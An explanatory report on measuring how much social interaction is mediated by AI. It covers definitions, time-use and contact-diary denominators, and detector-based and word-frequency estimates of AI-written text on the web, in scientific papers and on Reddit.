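# Measuring How Much Human Social Interaction Is Mediated by AI

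## What counts as AI-mediated interaction, and as a share of what

AI-mediated interaction is an exchange in which an AI system writes, edits, answers or conducts at least one side that a person would otherwise have handled. Examples include an email polished by a chatbot, a customer call answered by a synthetic voice, and an evening spent confiding in a companion app. Researchers estimate how common such exchanges have become using text detectors (which make errors), counts of accounts and traffic, company records, chat logs, surveys and diaries. No single statistic gives the share of social life that now passes through AI, partly because researchers must first choose which exchanges to count and what total to divide them by.

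People correct themselves using the reactions, corrections, advice and judgments they get from one another. If AI writes or answers many of the messages between them, they may lose some of this human-to-human feedback. A measure that changed early could warn of that loss. The loss matters for the gradual disempowerment hypothesis, which holds that people lose influence over society step by step as AI takes over the roles that gave them that influence.

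### Four kinds of mediation

The most familiar kind of AI-mediated interaction is the AI-assisted message, which a person sends after an AI has drafted or edited part of it. For example, a tenant might ask a chatbot to soften a complaint to the landlord, then read the result before sending it, and the tenant is responsible for the wording.

An AI-delegated message is one that an AI agent writes and sends for a person or a firm without anyone reviewing it first. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as sending messages or making calls, with little step-by-step direction.

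An AI conversation partner is an AI that a person talks to directly, knowingly or not. Whether such talk belongs in the count depends on what the person would otherwise have done. Someone who talks through a quarrel with a chatbot at midnight might otherwise have called a friend, searched the web or gone to sleep, and only the call would have been an exchange with a person.

Two AI agents may also interact on behalf of their owners, for example when one person's scheduling agent arranges a meeting time with another person's. This can happen without anyone reading the messages as they are sent.

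These kinds overlap because the same exchange can be a different kind for each participant. When a shop's AI support agent answers a customer, the shop is sending AI-delegated messages and the customer is talking to an AI conversation partner. Adding the shop's tally to the customers' reports would count the exchange twice. *Futuring Social Assemblages* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a design study with 24 online graduate students, distinguishes the primary user, who operates the AI, from the non-primary user, who may receive an AI-written email without knowing it. Surveys of senders and recipients could therefore give different shares for the same emails.

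### The term, and why agents strain it

Part of AI-mediated interaction had a name before chatbots were common. In 2020, Hancock, Naaman and Levy's *AI-Mediated Communication* defined its subject as communication between people in which a computational agent modifies, augments or generates messages on a communicator's behalf to achieve a communicative or interpersonal goal. The paper extended computer-mediated communication, an older field that studies how people interact through email, texting and video. In that field, people remain the authors of the messages that the technology carries.

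The examples at the time were modest: autocorrect, automatic emoji, and the "smart replies" that Gmail offers under an incoming email. The manuscript, which the journal received in November 2018, drew on experiments from the same period. Hohenstein and Jung had found that smart replies in text messaging were overly positive ("sounds great!"). Jakesch and colleagues had found that when people saw a mix of human-written and AI-written Airbnb profiles, they put less trust in those they thought were AI-written. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (2025) recounts how language models have since extended the idea to longer messages that adapt as a conversation develops.

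Hancock and colleagues also listed dimensions along which the tools vary, two of which directly affect counting. Magnitude is the extent of the changes, from a corrected spelling to an entirely new message. Anyone counting has to set a threshold, because including spelling fixes would cover a large part of all typed messages, far more than counting only whole drafts. Autonomy is the degree to which the AI can act without the sender's supervision. Here they drew on economists' model of a principal who delegates authority to an agent. A person choosing among smart replies keeps most of the control, but they already foresaw automated birthday wishes, scheduling and online dating conversations. *When AI Writes Your Email*, an account of the paper from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI), likewise placed messages sent with minimal human involvement "down the line".

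The definition thus included AI-delegated messages from the start, but its boundaries are unclear. Hancock and colleagues excluded talk with Siri and Alexa because these voice assistants represent no other individual, but they included a bot that a political candidate might use to talk with many voters. A company's support agent is harder to classify because it acts for a firm, yet the customer may receive an answer that no employee ever had in mind. Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026), in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, add that agents may belong to particular companies or act for interest groups, and coordinate with each other, in which case many apparently separate correspondents could be acting for one principal.

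The 2020 definition excludes a lonely person confiding in a chatbot, though such conversations may matter more than polished emails to the question of what people still get from one another. When two AI agents settle a matter by themselves, that is communication between people only in the sense that people own the software. *Intersubjective Model of AI-mediated Communication*, a 2025 paper, describes the closest arrangement to this in the research literature, in which a pair of AI agents sits between two people chatting by text and each person reads a version adapted for them. Even this is hard to count, because one conversation has two transcripts.

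*IMAGINE* (2022) makes a different criticism, that the definition covers only how people make messages and ignores how people receive them. This is fair to the wording but less fair to the paper, because Hancock and colleagues listed tools that work for the receiver, such as one that assesses whether a sender is lying. Still, an assistant that shortens a friend's long letter to two lines changes the message the reader gets about as much as a drafting tool does, and a study of the letter's text would not reveal that change.

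Hancock and colleagues also excluded the algorithms that rank news feeds, filter email and suggest friends, because they thought a concept that included these would be too broad to be useful for research. Anyone measuring the share of interaction mediated by AI almost has to exclude them too. These algorithms affect so much online communication that the share would start near its maximum and could rise very little.

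### The share as a fraction

Once it is clear which exchanges count, the share is

share = A ÷ (A + H)

where A is the amount of interaction with an AI on at least one side and H is the amount with people only. Both must cover the same population and period and use the same unit. The bottom of the fraction, A + H, is the denominator.

In one day, a person might send 40 messages, 10 of them drafted with AI, talk with people for 120 minutes and with a chatbot for 20, and make two customer calls, one of which an AI answers.

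| Unit | With AI | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages sent | 10 | 40 | 25% |
| Minutes of conversation, calls aside | 20 | 140 | 14% |
| Customer contacts | 1 | 2 | 50% |

All three figures are correct, but their average would be meaningless. Other units widen the range further. Suppose the AI-drafted messages are 80 words each and the rest are 15. Then 800 of the day's 1,250 typed words, or 64%, are in messages that AI helped write. If all ten drafts went to just one of the twelve people the sender wrote to, the share of relationships is 8%.

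Each unit of measurement has a weakness. Counting messages gives a condolence letter the same weight as "ok". Minutes work well for speech but poorly for text, because a written message has no natural duration. Firms can easily log customer contacts, but these are a small and unrepresentative part of anyone's dealings with others. Relationships are perhaps the most relevant unit for the worry about lost feedback, but they are the hardest to count, because a researcher has to know who is writing to whom and how much it matters to them.

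The share also depends on whether we count messages or senders. If one automated account sends 960 messages and four people each send ten without AI help, AI sends 96% of the messages but makes up 20% of the senders.

### How much people interact

The denominator is itself an estimate, and methods of estimating it define interaction differently. For the US, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey* (2026) interviewed about 6,100 people by telephone in 2025 about everything they had done the previous day, from 4 a.m. to 4 a.m. Americans aged 15 and over spent an average of 35 minutes a day socialising face to face or at social functions, down from 41 minutes in 2015. The share who did any socialising of this kind on an average day fell from 38% to 30%. This works out to roughly 108 minutes per participant in 2015 and 115 in 2025, so the overall average fell because fewer people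 socialised on a given day, while those who did spent at least as long on it as before. Personal calls, mail, email and texting took another 11 minutes or so a day (0.19 hours).

The resulting 46 minutes are a lower bound because interviewers record only the main activity. Talk between colleagues counts as work (3.3 hours a day), and talk over dinner counts as eating and drinking (1.2 hours). Time spent dealing with a service provider counts as purchases. Chatbots have no category, but under the Bureau's definitions, chatting with one for leisure would presumably count as games and computer use, which rose from 25 to 37 minutes over the same decade. The 2025 figures are also incomplete because a government shutdown stopped all interviews from October 1 to November 12, and the Bureau cannot say how much difference this made. Using the lower bound instead of a fuller count makes the chatbot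 share larger. Twenty minutes with a chatbot make up 14% of conversation if the person talks with others for 120 minutes, but 30% if we use the survey's 46 minutes.

Time spent socialising began to fall before chatbots arrived. *Americans of all ages are spending less time socializing* (Pandey, 2026), an Axios report, shows a drop over twenty years from 45 to 35 minutes a day, and from 60 to 35 among those aged 15 to 24. *National Trends for Social Connection*, a chart from the US health department (HHS), shows time with friends falling from 60 minutes a day in 2003 to 20 in 2020, though the pandemic exaggerates the decline. Such a trend can raise the AI share even if AI use stays the same. Five minutes a day with a chatbot is 10% of the combined total when people socialise for 45 minutes, and 12.5% when they socialise for 35.

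Epidemiologists count contacts instead of minutes because infections spread through contacts. *Repetition in social contacts* gives the usual definition of a contact as either touch or a two-way conversation of at least three words in the other person's presence. A brief exchange with a bus driver therefore counts, but a two-hour phone call does not. Goodfellow, Quilty and colleagues (2026) used a similar definition in *Social contact patterns in the United Kingdom following the COVID-19 pandemic*, for which 13,238 people kept a one-day diary between December 2024 and March 2025. The average was 9.1 contacts a day (7.8 for adults and 13.8 for children), compared with 11.7 in an earlier British survey from 2005–2006.

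That fall of about a fifth is uncertain. The older survey used paper diaries with room for 30 contacts and left large groups out of its analysis, whereas groups supplied about three-fifths of the contacts reported in the new one. If both surveys had counted contacts in the same way, the fall could be steeper. But the new diary asked for more detail about each contact, and tired respondents may have skipped some, which would exaggerate the fall. Levels differ even more between countries. *Social Contact Patterns and Age Mixing before and during COVID-19 Pandemic, Greece* gives 20.4 contacts a day before the pandemic, while *Social contact patterns during the early COVID-19 pandemic in Norway* gives 11.9 for adults in 2017. Diaries are therefore more reliable for tracking change within one series than for estimating a level, and even then a change can coincide with the spread of chatbots but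 have another cause. British contacts rose by 40% from 6.5 a day in late 2022, when chatbots were spreading, because people were still coming out of the pandemic.

Recordings come closest to measuring talk itself. In *Are women really (not) more talkative than men?*, Tidwell, Danvers and colleagues (2025) pooled 22 samples from the US, Switzerland, Serbia and Australia, with 2,197 people who wore a small audio recorder at some point between 2005 and 2019. The recorder switched on at intervals, in many samples for 30 seconds every 12 minutes. Transcribers wrote down the wearer's words, and the researchers scaled the count up to a full day. For example, someone who spoke 3,200 words in 400 clips of 30 seconds averaged 8 words a clip, which is 960 an hour, or 16,320 over 17 waking hours. Participants averaged 12,792 words a day. Individual estimates ranged from 62 to 124,134, but each is rough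 because there was under three hours of audio per person on average.

The team set out to compare men and women, but looked for a trend over time after noticing a gap between their average and the 15,959 words a day found in a 2007 study with the same method. Each later year of data collection was associated with 338 fewer words a day (95% interval 25 to 652). This evidence is only suggestive, because year varies only between samples, and the samples differed in many other ways. The two large groups of people over 65 wore the recorder between 2015 and 2017, and in these data the over-65s speak about 9,500 words a day, against about 17,000 for people aged 25 to 64. The trend model didn't include age, so some of the slope may reflect who wore the recorder in which year. A better comparison is between the 2007 participants, who were all college students, and the 18-to-24-year-olds in the newer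 samples, who averaged about 12,200 words a day, still well below the 2007 figure.

Matthias Mehl, who led the 2007 study, has since published the trend separately with Valeria Pfeifer. In an interview for *Are we talking less?* (Rajalakshmi, 2026), Mehl put the yearly loss at 452 words for people under 25 and 314 for everyone older. He said typed words may have made up the difference, so the total across all channels could even have grown. UMKC's *Are We Talking Less Than We Used To?*, from Pfeifer's university, notes that the decline in speech coincided with the rise of texting and social media but that the study cannot show the cause. Whichever way the total has moved, speech makes up most of it. The person in the worked example had AI's help with messages containing 64% of the day's typed words. Those same 800 words are about 6% of the total once an average day's speech is included.

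### Why the largest part is the least observed

Speech leaves no trace unless someone records it, and recordings capture people who never agreed to take part. To protect them, researchers discard much of the evidence. In the project behind *Grandchild contact and grandparents’ positive and negative emotions in daily life*, the team did not transcribe what participants' conversation partners said, on ethical grounds, and participants could delete any clip they considered private. Only 63% of the grandparents' observations had audio data. Tidwell and colleagues share their word counts but cannot release the recordings or transcripts, so nobody outside the team can use them to answer new questions, such as who or what a participant was talking to.

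Diary studies don't need a microphone, but they depend on participants' memory and patience. Goodfellow and colleagues recruited people a day ahead and urged them to note contacts as they happened, but only 58% of adults said they had kept a list, and 70% of those who filled in the first questionnaire never completed the second. The researchers expect that people forgot brief exchanges with strangers, which are among the small conversations Mehl suspects are disappearing.

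Public text, such as reviews, is far easier to collect than recordings from wearable devices, so researchers have increasingly relied on it. If AI is more common in writing than in speech, a share taken from public text will overstate AI's share of all interaction. Public text also omits private conversations with chatbots, which biases the estimate downward. Recordings of daily life could in principle show how these two errors compare, but Mehl's series stops in 2019, before the current chatbots existed. New recordings would also need a different method, because a transcript of only the wearer's speech may look much the same whether the wearer is talking to a voice assistant or a friend.

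## How text detection estimates the AI-written share

Most estimates of how much writing comes from AI begin with a detector, which is software that judges from the text alone whether an AI wrote or edited it. Some detectors are classifiers trained on labelled examples of human and AI writing. Others measure how predictable a text is to a language model, because AI tends to choose more predictable words than people do. All detectors make mistakes, and these carry over into a simple count of flagged texts. For example, a detector that wrongly flags one human text in fifty would put the AI-written share of a 1995 newspaper archive at about 2%, when the true share is zero.

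### Correcting a count of flagged texts

Two rates describe a detector's errors. Sensitivity is the share of AI-written texts that it flags. Specificity is the share of human-written texts that it correctly leaves unflagged. The flag rate in any collection combines correct flags and false ones:

flag rate = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity)

Here prevalence is the true share of AI-written texts. Rearranging gives the Rogan–Gladen formula, which epidemiologists use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

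prevalence = (flag rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a detector with a sensitivity of 0.80 flags 3% of the letters that a newspaper receives. If its specificity is 0.99, the estimated AI-written share is (0.03 − 0.01) ÷ (0.80 − 0.01), or about 2.5%. Out of 10,000 letters, AI would have written about 250, and the 300 flagged letters would include about 200 of these and 100 written by people. If the specificity is 0.97, the estimate is zero, because the detector would flag 3% of the letters even if people had written every one.

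Sensitivity matters more once AI text is common. With a flag rate of 30% and a sensitivity of 0.80, the estimate is 37% if the specificity is 0.99 and 35% if it is 0.97. But if the specificity is 0.99 and the sensitivity is 0.60, the estimate rises to 49%. Some researchers subtract only the false alarms, which leaves 2% in the newspaper example. That is a lower bound because it ignores the AI-written letters the detector missed.

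The formula's estimate is accurate only if the two rates are, and these depend on the kind of text. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, set a detector's threshold so that it flagged 1% of the human-written English texts in a benchmark (a standard set of labelled examples). They then ran it on web pages from before 2022, when AI text was rare. It flagged 4.5% of the English-only pages and 28.5% of the pages that combined English with another language. The false alarms clustered on particular sites, so the detector may have been reacting more to page templates than to the prose. If a detector with a sensitivity of 0.72 flags 10% of pages, the estimated AI-written share is 12.7% using the benchmark's specificity and 8.1% using the specificity from the pre-2022 English-only pages.

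### Estimating from word frequencies

Researchers can also estimate the AI-written share of a whole collection without classifying any single text. In *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024) found that in the 2024 peer reviews for ICLR, an AI conference, a sentence was about 35 times as likely as before to contain "meticulous" and about ten times as likely to contain "commendable". One use of "meticulous" doesn't prove that AI wrote a review, but the word's frequency across the whole collection can help estimate the AI-written share.

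Their mixture model assumes that a fraction α of the sentences in a collection come from AI and the rest from people. It estimates α in four steps:

1. Take text from before ChatGPT and record, for each word t, the share pₜ of human sentences that contain it.
2. Have an AI write comparable text, and record the share qₜ of its sentences that contain the word.
3. For each sentence x in the collection, compute its probability P(x) if a person wrote it, by multiplying pₜ for every listed word that is present and 1 − pₜ for every one that is absent. Compute Q(x), its probability if an AI wrote it, from qₜ in the same way.
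4. Find the α that makes the whole collection most probable, which is the one that maximises the log-likelihood

L(α) = Σ log[(1 − α)P(xᵢ) + αQ(xᵢ)]

A case with one word shows how this works. Suppose "intricate" appears in 1% of human sentences and 11% of AI sentences, and that 3 of the 100 sentences in a collection contain it. The log-likelihood is then

L(α) = 3 log(0.01 + 0.10α) + 97 log(0.99 − 0.10α)

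which is −14.8 at α = 0, −13.5 at α = 0.2 and −14.4 at α = 0.5. It peaks at α = 0.2, where the model expects exactly 3% of sentences to contain the word, so the estimate is that AI wrote 20% of the sentences. The Rogan–Gladen formula gives the same answer if we treat the word as a detector with a sensitivity of 0.11 and a specificity of 0.99. Such a detector is useless for judging one sentence, and even 100 sentences barely distinguish 20% from 50%. The method gets its precision from using many words and thousands of sentences.

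Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers*, applied the model to 1.1 million papers. To get AI text on the same subjects as the human text, they had a language model outline human paragraphs and then write new ones from the outlines. They tested the method on papers from 2022 mixed with known amounts of AI text, from 0% to 25%, and the estimates were within 3.5 percentage points of the true share. They estimated that by September 2024 the AI share was 22.5% of the sentences in computer science abstracts and 7.7% in mathematics abstracts. The method tends to overestimate low shares and underestimate high ones. It gave 2.4% for computer science in November 2022, just before ChatGPT came out, when the true share must have been close to zero.

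Excess-vocabulary counts need no AI-written reference text. *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (2024) borrows the idea of excess mortality, the number of deaths above what earlier years would predict. Researchers project how many papers should contain a word and compare this with how many do. If the projection is 2% and the actual figure is 9%, AI helped with at least 7% of the papers, provided that people's own use of the word has not changed. The true share could be far higher, since the count misses every AI-assisted paper that lacks the word. But words also become popular for other reasons, as "mitogenome" did in 2016, mostly because of one journal, *Mitochondrial DNA*.

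A more recent word-frequency study, *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (2026), examines the full texts of open-access papers in PubMed Central and finds an excess of AI-linked vocabulary in 89% of them by the end of 2025. This is four times the figure for computer science abstracts in 2024, but it is a share of papers, while the earlier figure is a share of sentences. If AI wrote a randomly chosen tenth of all paragraphs, 88% of papers with 20 paragraphs would contain at least one. So AI could have contributed to nearly every paper even if people still wrote most of the text.

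### A model with two detectors and five million pages

Visokay and colleagues made the most elaborate attempt so far to correct for detector error when they estimated the share of web pages that contain AI-written or AI-edited text. They analysed 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive that scans the web roughly once a month. The pages came from 71 scans between January 2019 and August 2026, and each had at least 500 characters of main text.

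A classifier called Open Pangram scored every page. Binoculars, which measures how predictable a text is, also scored the pages containing English. Nobody knows which pages AI really wrote, so the model allows for both possibilities. If θ is the prevalence in some group of pages, and the subscripts stand for the two detectors, the probability that both flag a page is

θ × sensitivity₁ × sensitivity₂ + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity₁) × (1 − specificity₂)

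with similar expressions for pages that one detector or neither flags. Multiplying the rates assumes that the detectors make their mistakes independently. This held for human text: among 1.77 million English pages from before 2022, both detectors flagged 5,278, and chance alone would have produced 5,422. On AI text they tended to miss the same items, which violates the assumption.

The Rogan–Gladen formula takes the error rates as known. The Bayesian model instead starts with a range of plausible values for each rate and estimates them together with the prevalence, so uncertainty about the detectors widens the final interval. The 30 scans from before 2022 serve as controls, because nearly every flag in them must be a false alarm. To check this, the team ran a commercial detector, Pangram 4, on 20,100 of the control pages. It flagged two, neither of them among the 1,593 that Open Pangram had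 flagged. Sensitivity has to be estimated from benchmarks, since the web has no labelled AI pages. In one large benchmark, Open Pangram caught 72% of the AI-written English texts and 36% of those in other languages.

The last step is to reweight the results. The team deliberately sampled many pages from prominent sites, which are rare on the web, so a simple average would have given those sites too much weight. They estimated the AI-written share separately for each combination of language, length, domain type and prominence, then weighted each estimate by how many such pages exist. The estimates for August 2026 were 11.6% on the most prominent sites and 27.5% on the most obscure. A sample with equal numbers of pages from both would average 19.6%, but if the web had nine obscure pages for every prominent one, the correct average would be 25.9%.

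The estimated AI-written share across all pages was 23.6%, with a 95% interval of 22.9% to 24.4%. Its yearly increase had grown from 4.6 percentage points in 2023–2024 to 8.1 since January 2025.

That narrow interval is valid only if the model's assumptions are correct. A detector may flag more pages because AI text has become more common or because the detector has become worse at recognising human text, and the web data cannot show which. The main model lets the error rates change once, after 2021. If they are held constant, the estimate rises to 27.7%, but the model fits the data much worse. In a small pilot, Visokay and colleagues let specificity change gradually. The model then estimated a final share between 9% and 22%, with a decline late in the series. The single-change and gradual versions fitted the pilot data about equally well. The acceleration and the estimate of roughly a quarter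 therefore both depend partly on the assumption of a single change.

The second detector, Binoculars, also helped less than the design suggests. It caught 34–73% of the AI texts in the English benchmarks, but flagged only 8–13% of the recent web pages that Open Pangram flagged. On some groups of pages, it did no better than chance. In practice, the estimate relies mainly on Open Pangram.

### Why estimates for the web range from 10% to 50%

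Three other recent studies give very different figures. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a Pew Research Center essay, found signs of AI authorship on 10% of English-language pages in July 2026. Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, put the AI-written share of newly published websites at about 35% by mid-2025. Graphite, a marketing agency, classed 49.9% of new English articles in the first quarter of 2026 as primarily AI-generated in *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*.

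| Study | Pages in the denominator | What counts as AI | Corrected for detector error? | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | English pages of any age, July 2026 | Written or substantially edited by AI | No | 10% |
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages of any age and language with at least 500 characters of main text, August 2026 | Written or edited by AI | Yes | 24% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English pages with a paragraph of at least 100 words, first half of 2025 | AI-generated or AI-assisted | No | 35% |
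| Graphite | New English articles of at least 100 words, January to March 2026 | Mostly AI | No | 50% |

Much of the spread comes from the age of the pages. People wrote many of the web's pages before ChatGPT existed, so AI's share of all pages is lower than its share of new ones. In Pew's data for July 2026, the share was 10% for all pages but 35% for those with a publication date after ChatGPT's release. The two figures are consistent if about 29% of pages are that recent. However, only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date, and these are not a random sample.

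Pew Research Center notes that its 35% figure matches that of Dolezal and colleagues. The match is partly a coincidence, because Pew's figure covers everything published since November 2022 and theirs covers only pages new in 2025. The same distinction between accumulated and new pages helps explain why Graphite found that AI's share of new articles has stayed near 50% since early 2025, while Visokay and colleagues found a rising share among all pages. The share among all pages keeps rising as long as new pages contain more AI text than existing ones, even if the share among new pages has levelled off.

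The studies also sampled different kinds of pages. Graphite kept only articles and "listicles" whose code marked them as articles, and it notes that many companies publish AI-written content to attract visitors cheaply. Such a sample excludes pages like a shop's opening hours or a club's membership rules. According to Visokay and colleagues, Dolezal and colleagues took one page per site, which gives small sites as much weight as huge ones, and AI text is more common on obscure sites. Requiring a long paragraph also raises the share. Visokay and colleagues estimated that 30% of pages with 300 words or more contained AI text, about twice the share for pages with fewer than 150 words.

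Graphite's figure is the highest even though its definition of AI-written is the strictest. It counts an article only if AI appears to have produced most of it, while the other three studies also count pages that AI only edited. Graphite averaged the results of three detectors, and correcting for their average measured error rates would lower its estimate only from 49.9% to about 49.6%. But it measured missed detections only on articles written entirely by AI, not on AI drafts that a person had revised. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) also cautions that many articles now mix human and AI writing. Graphite's estimate was 50.9% in late 2025 and 49.9% a quarter later, both so close to half that the likely error could change whether AI or people appear to write more articles.

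The hardest gap to explain is between Pew's estimate and that of Visokay and colleagues, because both used the same archive and the same detector, a month apart. Pew's restriction to English cannot explain its lower figure, since Visokay and colleagues found AI text on 32.8% of English-only pages and 17.0% of pages with no English. Pew's 10% should therefore be compared with their 32.8%.

Visokay and colleagues' 33% is higher than Pew's 10% partly because the two studies calculated the share over different sets of pages. Visokay and colleagues dropped pages with under 500 characters of main text, which removed 42% of the pages in the archive. If English pages were dropped at the same rate and none of the dropped pages contained AI text, the AI-written share would be 19% of all English pages. They also removed menus and other standard page elements, while Pew gave the detector the entire body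 text. Visokay and colleagues estimate that without these steps, the detector would have flagged between 13% and 19% of English pages. They say this range brackets Pew's 10%, but Pew's figure is below it.

Different thresholds probably explain some of the remaining difference. Open Pangram scores each page from 0 to 1, and Pew Research Center counted pages that scored at least 0.2, a cut-off chosen to match the results of a commercial Pangram model. This cut-off flagged only about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, compared with 4.5% of English-only pages in the other study. Pew's test therefore seems stricter, which would also make it miss more AI text. Pew did not correct for missed pages. If the detector caught 72% of AI pages, as it did in the English benchmark, Pew's 10% estimate would become about 13%.

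Both studies found a higher AI-written share on .com pages than on .edu and .gov pages, and a steep rise since 2022, but their estimates of the share differ. Pew flagged about 10% of .com pages in 2026 and about 1% of .edu and .gov pages, while the corrected estimates of Visokay and colleagues were 30% for .com and 6% for .edu and .gov. Even closely related detectors can disagree about an individual page. Pew's two Pangram models gave the same verdict on 96% of pages, but most pages are easy to classify because they show no sign of AI. Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement expected by chance, was only 0.61, where 1 is perfect agreement.

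None of the four percentages is an estimate of the share of human interaction that AI mediates, because they come from web pages, not conversations. When a roofing firm uses AI to describe its services, the text may replace a copywriter's work or fill a page that the firm would otherwise never have written, and in neither case has anyone lost an exchange with another person. Common Crawl also doesn't include content behind logins or inside apps, where people do most of their online talking. The percentages are useful here because they show how much careful estimates can differ, even for text that anyone can download.

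### Which way detectors err

The shortness of messages is the main obstacle to using detectors on conversation. Dolezal and colleagues tested Binoculars on texts of one to ten words, and it detected 62% of the AI-written ones and wrongly flagged 35% of the human ones. At these rates, the denominator of the Rogan–Gladen fraction is only 0.27, so an error of one percentage point in the flag rate moves the estimate by almost four. Where AI-written text is rare, an uncorrected count would be far too high. Results improved sharply above 50 words, which is why studies of the web exclude short texts. Open Pangram requires at least 50 words, and Visokay and colleagues' study set a minimum of 500 characters, or about 80 words. Most text messages are much shorter than either minimum.

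Light editing usually lowers estimates. In one test set, people wrote essays and scientific texts with an AI that typically supplied about three-quarters of the text. Visokay and colleagues report that Open Pangram flagged 94% of these documents and Binoculars 34%. Where AI had supplied less than a quarter of the text, the Pangram models still flagged at least a quarter of the documents, but could miss many of the others. Light editing has almost no effect on the mixture model's estimate. When Liang and colleagues had an AI proofread abstracts, the estimated share rose by only about one percentage point. The mixture model therefore suits a study of heavy AI use, but would leave out many AI-assisted messages. Researchers who count words can also overestimate the share if they treat a whole page as AI-written because of one paragraph.

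For languages other than English, the main risk is also an undercount. Open Pangram detected only 36% of the AI texts in the multilingual benchmark, while the commercial Pangram 4 detected 71%, so the weakness is largely in the open detector. Dolezal and colleagues tested texts in five languages and reported perfect accuracy for another commercial version above 50 words. However, more than half of the non-English pages in Visokay and colleagues' sample were in languages that none of their test sets covered. Their estimate of the AI-written share ranged from 13% to 18% for pages without English, depending on the model's settings, but stayed between 32% and 34% for English-only pages.

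Text detection can also overestimate AI use among people writing in a second language. Earlier research found that detectors wrongly flagged essays by language learners, perhaps because a limited vocabulary makes text more predictable. The mixture model seems less prone to this error, since Liang and colleagues got low estimates for papers from 2022, many of which had multilingual authors. In biology preprints from after 2022, they found more AI use in those from China and continental Europe than in those from North America and the UK, and suggested that authors were getting help with their English. A high flag rate among second-language writers can therefore reflect real use as well as error. To separate the two, a researcher needs text that the same group of writers produced before ChatGPT, which a general benchmark does not provide.

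New AI models tend to lower a detector's sensitivity, because it was trained on the output of older ones. Visokay and colleagues found that Open Pangram caught 90% of fully AI-written English texts in their full test set, but only 73% of those left after they removed texts that resembled its training data. By contrast, the three detectors in Graphite's test missed at most 5% of articles by GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. However, every article came from the same kind of prompt, and the test cannot cover models released later. Commercial detectors may keep up through frequent retraining, but then a change in the flag rate may come from the new version of the detector and not from the writing.

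People can hide AI use by rewriting the phrases that give it away, which lowers every estimate that depends on those phrases. Liang and colleagues cite research by Lepp and Smith in which peer reviewers took words such as "delve" as signs that an author was not a native English speaker, and authors who anticipated this tried to remove traces of ChatGPT from their papers. Pew's word counts may show something similar. On pages published since ChatGPT's release, words from a list of typical AI vocabulary appeared about 26 times per 10,000 words in both early 2024 and early 2026. Over the same period, em dashes doubled and the flagged share of all .com pages rose from 3.8% to 9.4%. Writers may have deleted the listed words, or newer models may use them less, but either way a count based on the list would not have shown the growth. Watermarks would be harder to remove by changing a few words,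 but they require the AI provider's cooperation.

### When people start to sound like AI

People also pick up phrases from what they read. Someone who spends hours a day with a chatbot may begin to use "delve" or "pivotal" in their own writing, and a detector may then attribute those sentences to AI. This bias raises estimates, possibly by a lot. In the one-word example above, the 20% estimate of AI's share assumed that people use "intricate" in 1% of their own sentences. If that rate had since risen to 2%, the correct estimate would be 11%.

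Every method described here learns what human writing looks like from text that predates widespread AI use, and so assumes that people still write in much the same way. Checks on old text cannot test that assumption. A detector's specificity could decline over time if, for example, human writers gradually pick up AI phrasing. Visokay and colleagues allowed for a gradual decline in the pilot that gave an estimate of 9% to 22%. The pilot shows how much the estimate depends on whether people have changed how they write, but it does not show that they have.

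Unscripted speech could provide a better control. People don't use chatbots to draft casual conversation, so if words that AI overuses became more common there, the increase would show how much people had adopted them. Researchers could then raise the word frequencies they expect from human writers before estimating the AI-written share of recent text, although people may pick up new words at different rates in speech and in writing. Prepared talks and many podcasts are less suitable because the speaker may be reading a script that AI helped to write.

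It also matters whether a person has picked up a chatbot's vocabulary or is sending text the chatbot wrote. A friend who writes "that's a pivotal decision" after months of using a chatbot is still giving their own opinion, and the exchange is not AI-mediated in the sense defined earlier. The exchange is AI-mediated if the friend pastes a chatbot's reply into a text message. The two messages can be identical, in which case no detector that uses only the text can tell them apart.

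## AI-written text in replies, reviews and complaints

Detectors don't work on most private messages, but they can work on longer public texts, and researchers have used them to study forum comments, peer reviews of scientific papers, complaints to regulators and customer reviews of businesses. Estimates of AI use range from under 1% of long Reddit comments to around half of the peer reviews at some recent conferences. Only part of that gap reflects how people use AI, because the studies also differ in what they count and how strictly.

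### Replies on Reddit

For *Machines in the Crowd?*, La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025) collected 38.1 million comments from 51 popular subreddits, Reddit's topic-based communities, between January 2022 and December 2024. They scored each comment with Fast-DetectGPT, a detector that compares the probability a language model assigns to a text with the probabilities it assigns to altered versions of it. They counted a comment as AI-written only if the detector gave at least a 99% probability that it was.

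By this strict test there was little AI text. The highest monthly shares were 6.3% in r/askscience and 7.7% in r/malefashionadvice, both in July 2023, and 8.5% in r/teenagers in February 2023. The share in r/politics never passed 1.3%. On average, no more than about 2% of users posted any AI-written comments, and after the first months AI wrote roughly a fifth of what those users posted. If these users commented about as often as everyone else, AI wrote around 0.4% of the comments in the study.

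That figure covers only the 9.0 million comments of at least 250 tokens, or roughly 190 words, because La Cava and colleagues excluded shorter ones. There is no estimate for the other 29 million, three-quarters of the total. AI may well be rarer among them, since even within the long group, flagged comments tended to be longer than the rest (335 words against 264 in the information-seeking subreddits). If AI wrote none of the short comments, its share of all comments would be about a quarter of its share of the long ones. But any one-line replies copied from a chatbot would also be among the 29 million. La Cava and colleagues think researchers would need to develop new detectors to study X and Bluesky, where most posts are short.

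The estimate for long comments is probably too low. Lowering the threshold from 99% to 95% doubled it. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026), which used the same detector on a different sample, reports that the detector could reliably recognise comments from only one AI model, GPT-4o. La Cava and colleagues may therefore have missed many comments that people wrote with other models. They also cite research by Sun and colleagues, who used a trained classifier on 982,000 Reddit posts from 2022 to mid-2024 and estimated that about 2.5% were AI-written. Sun and colleagues found a share of roughly 40% on Medium, a blogging site, and Quora, a question-and-answer site.

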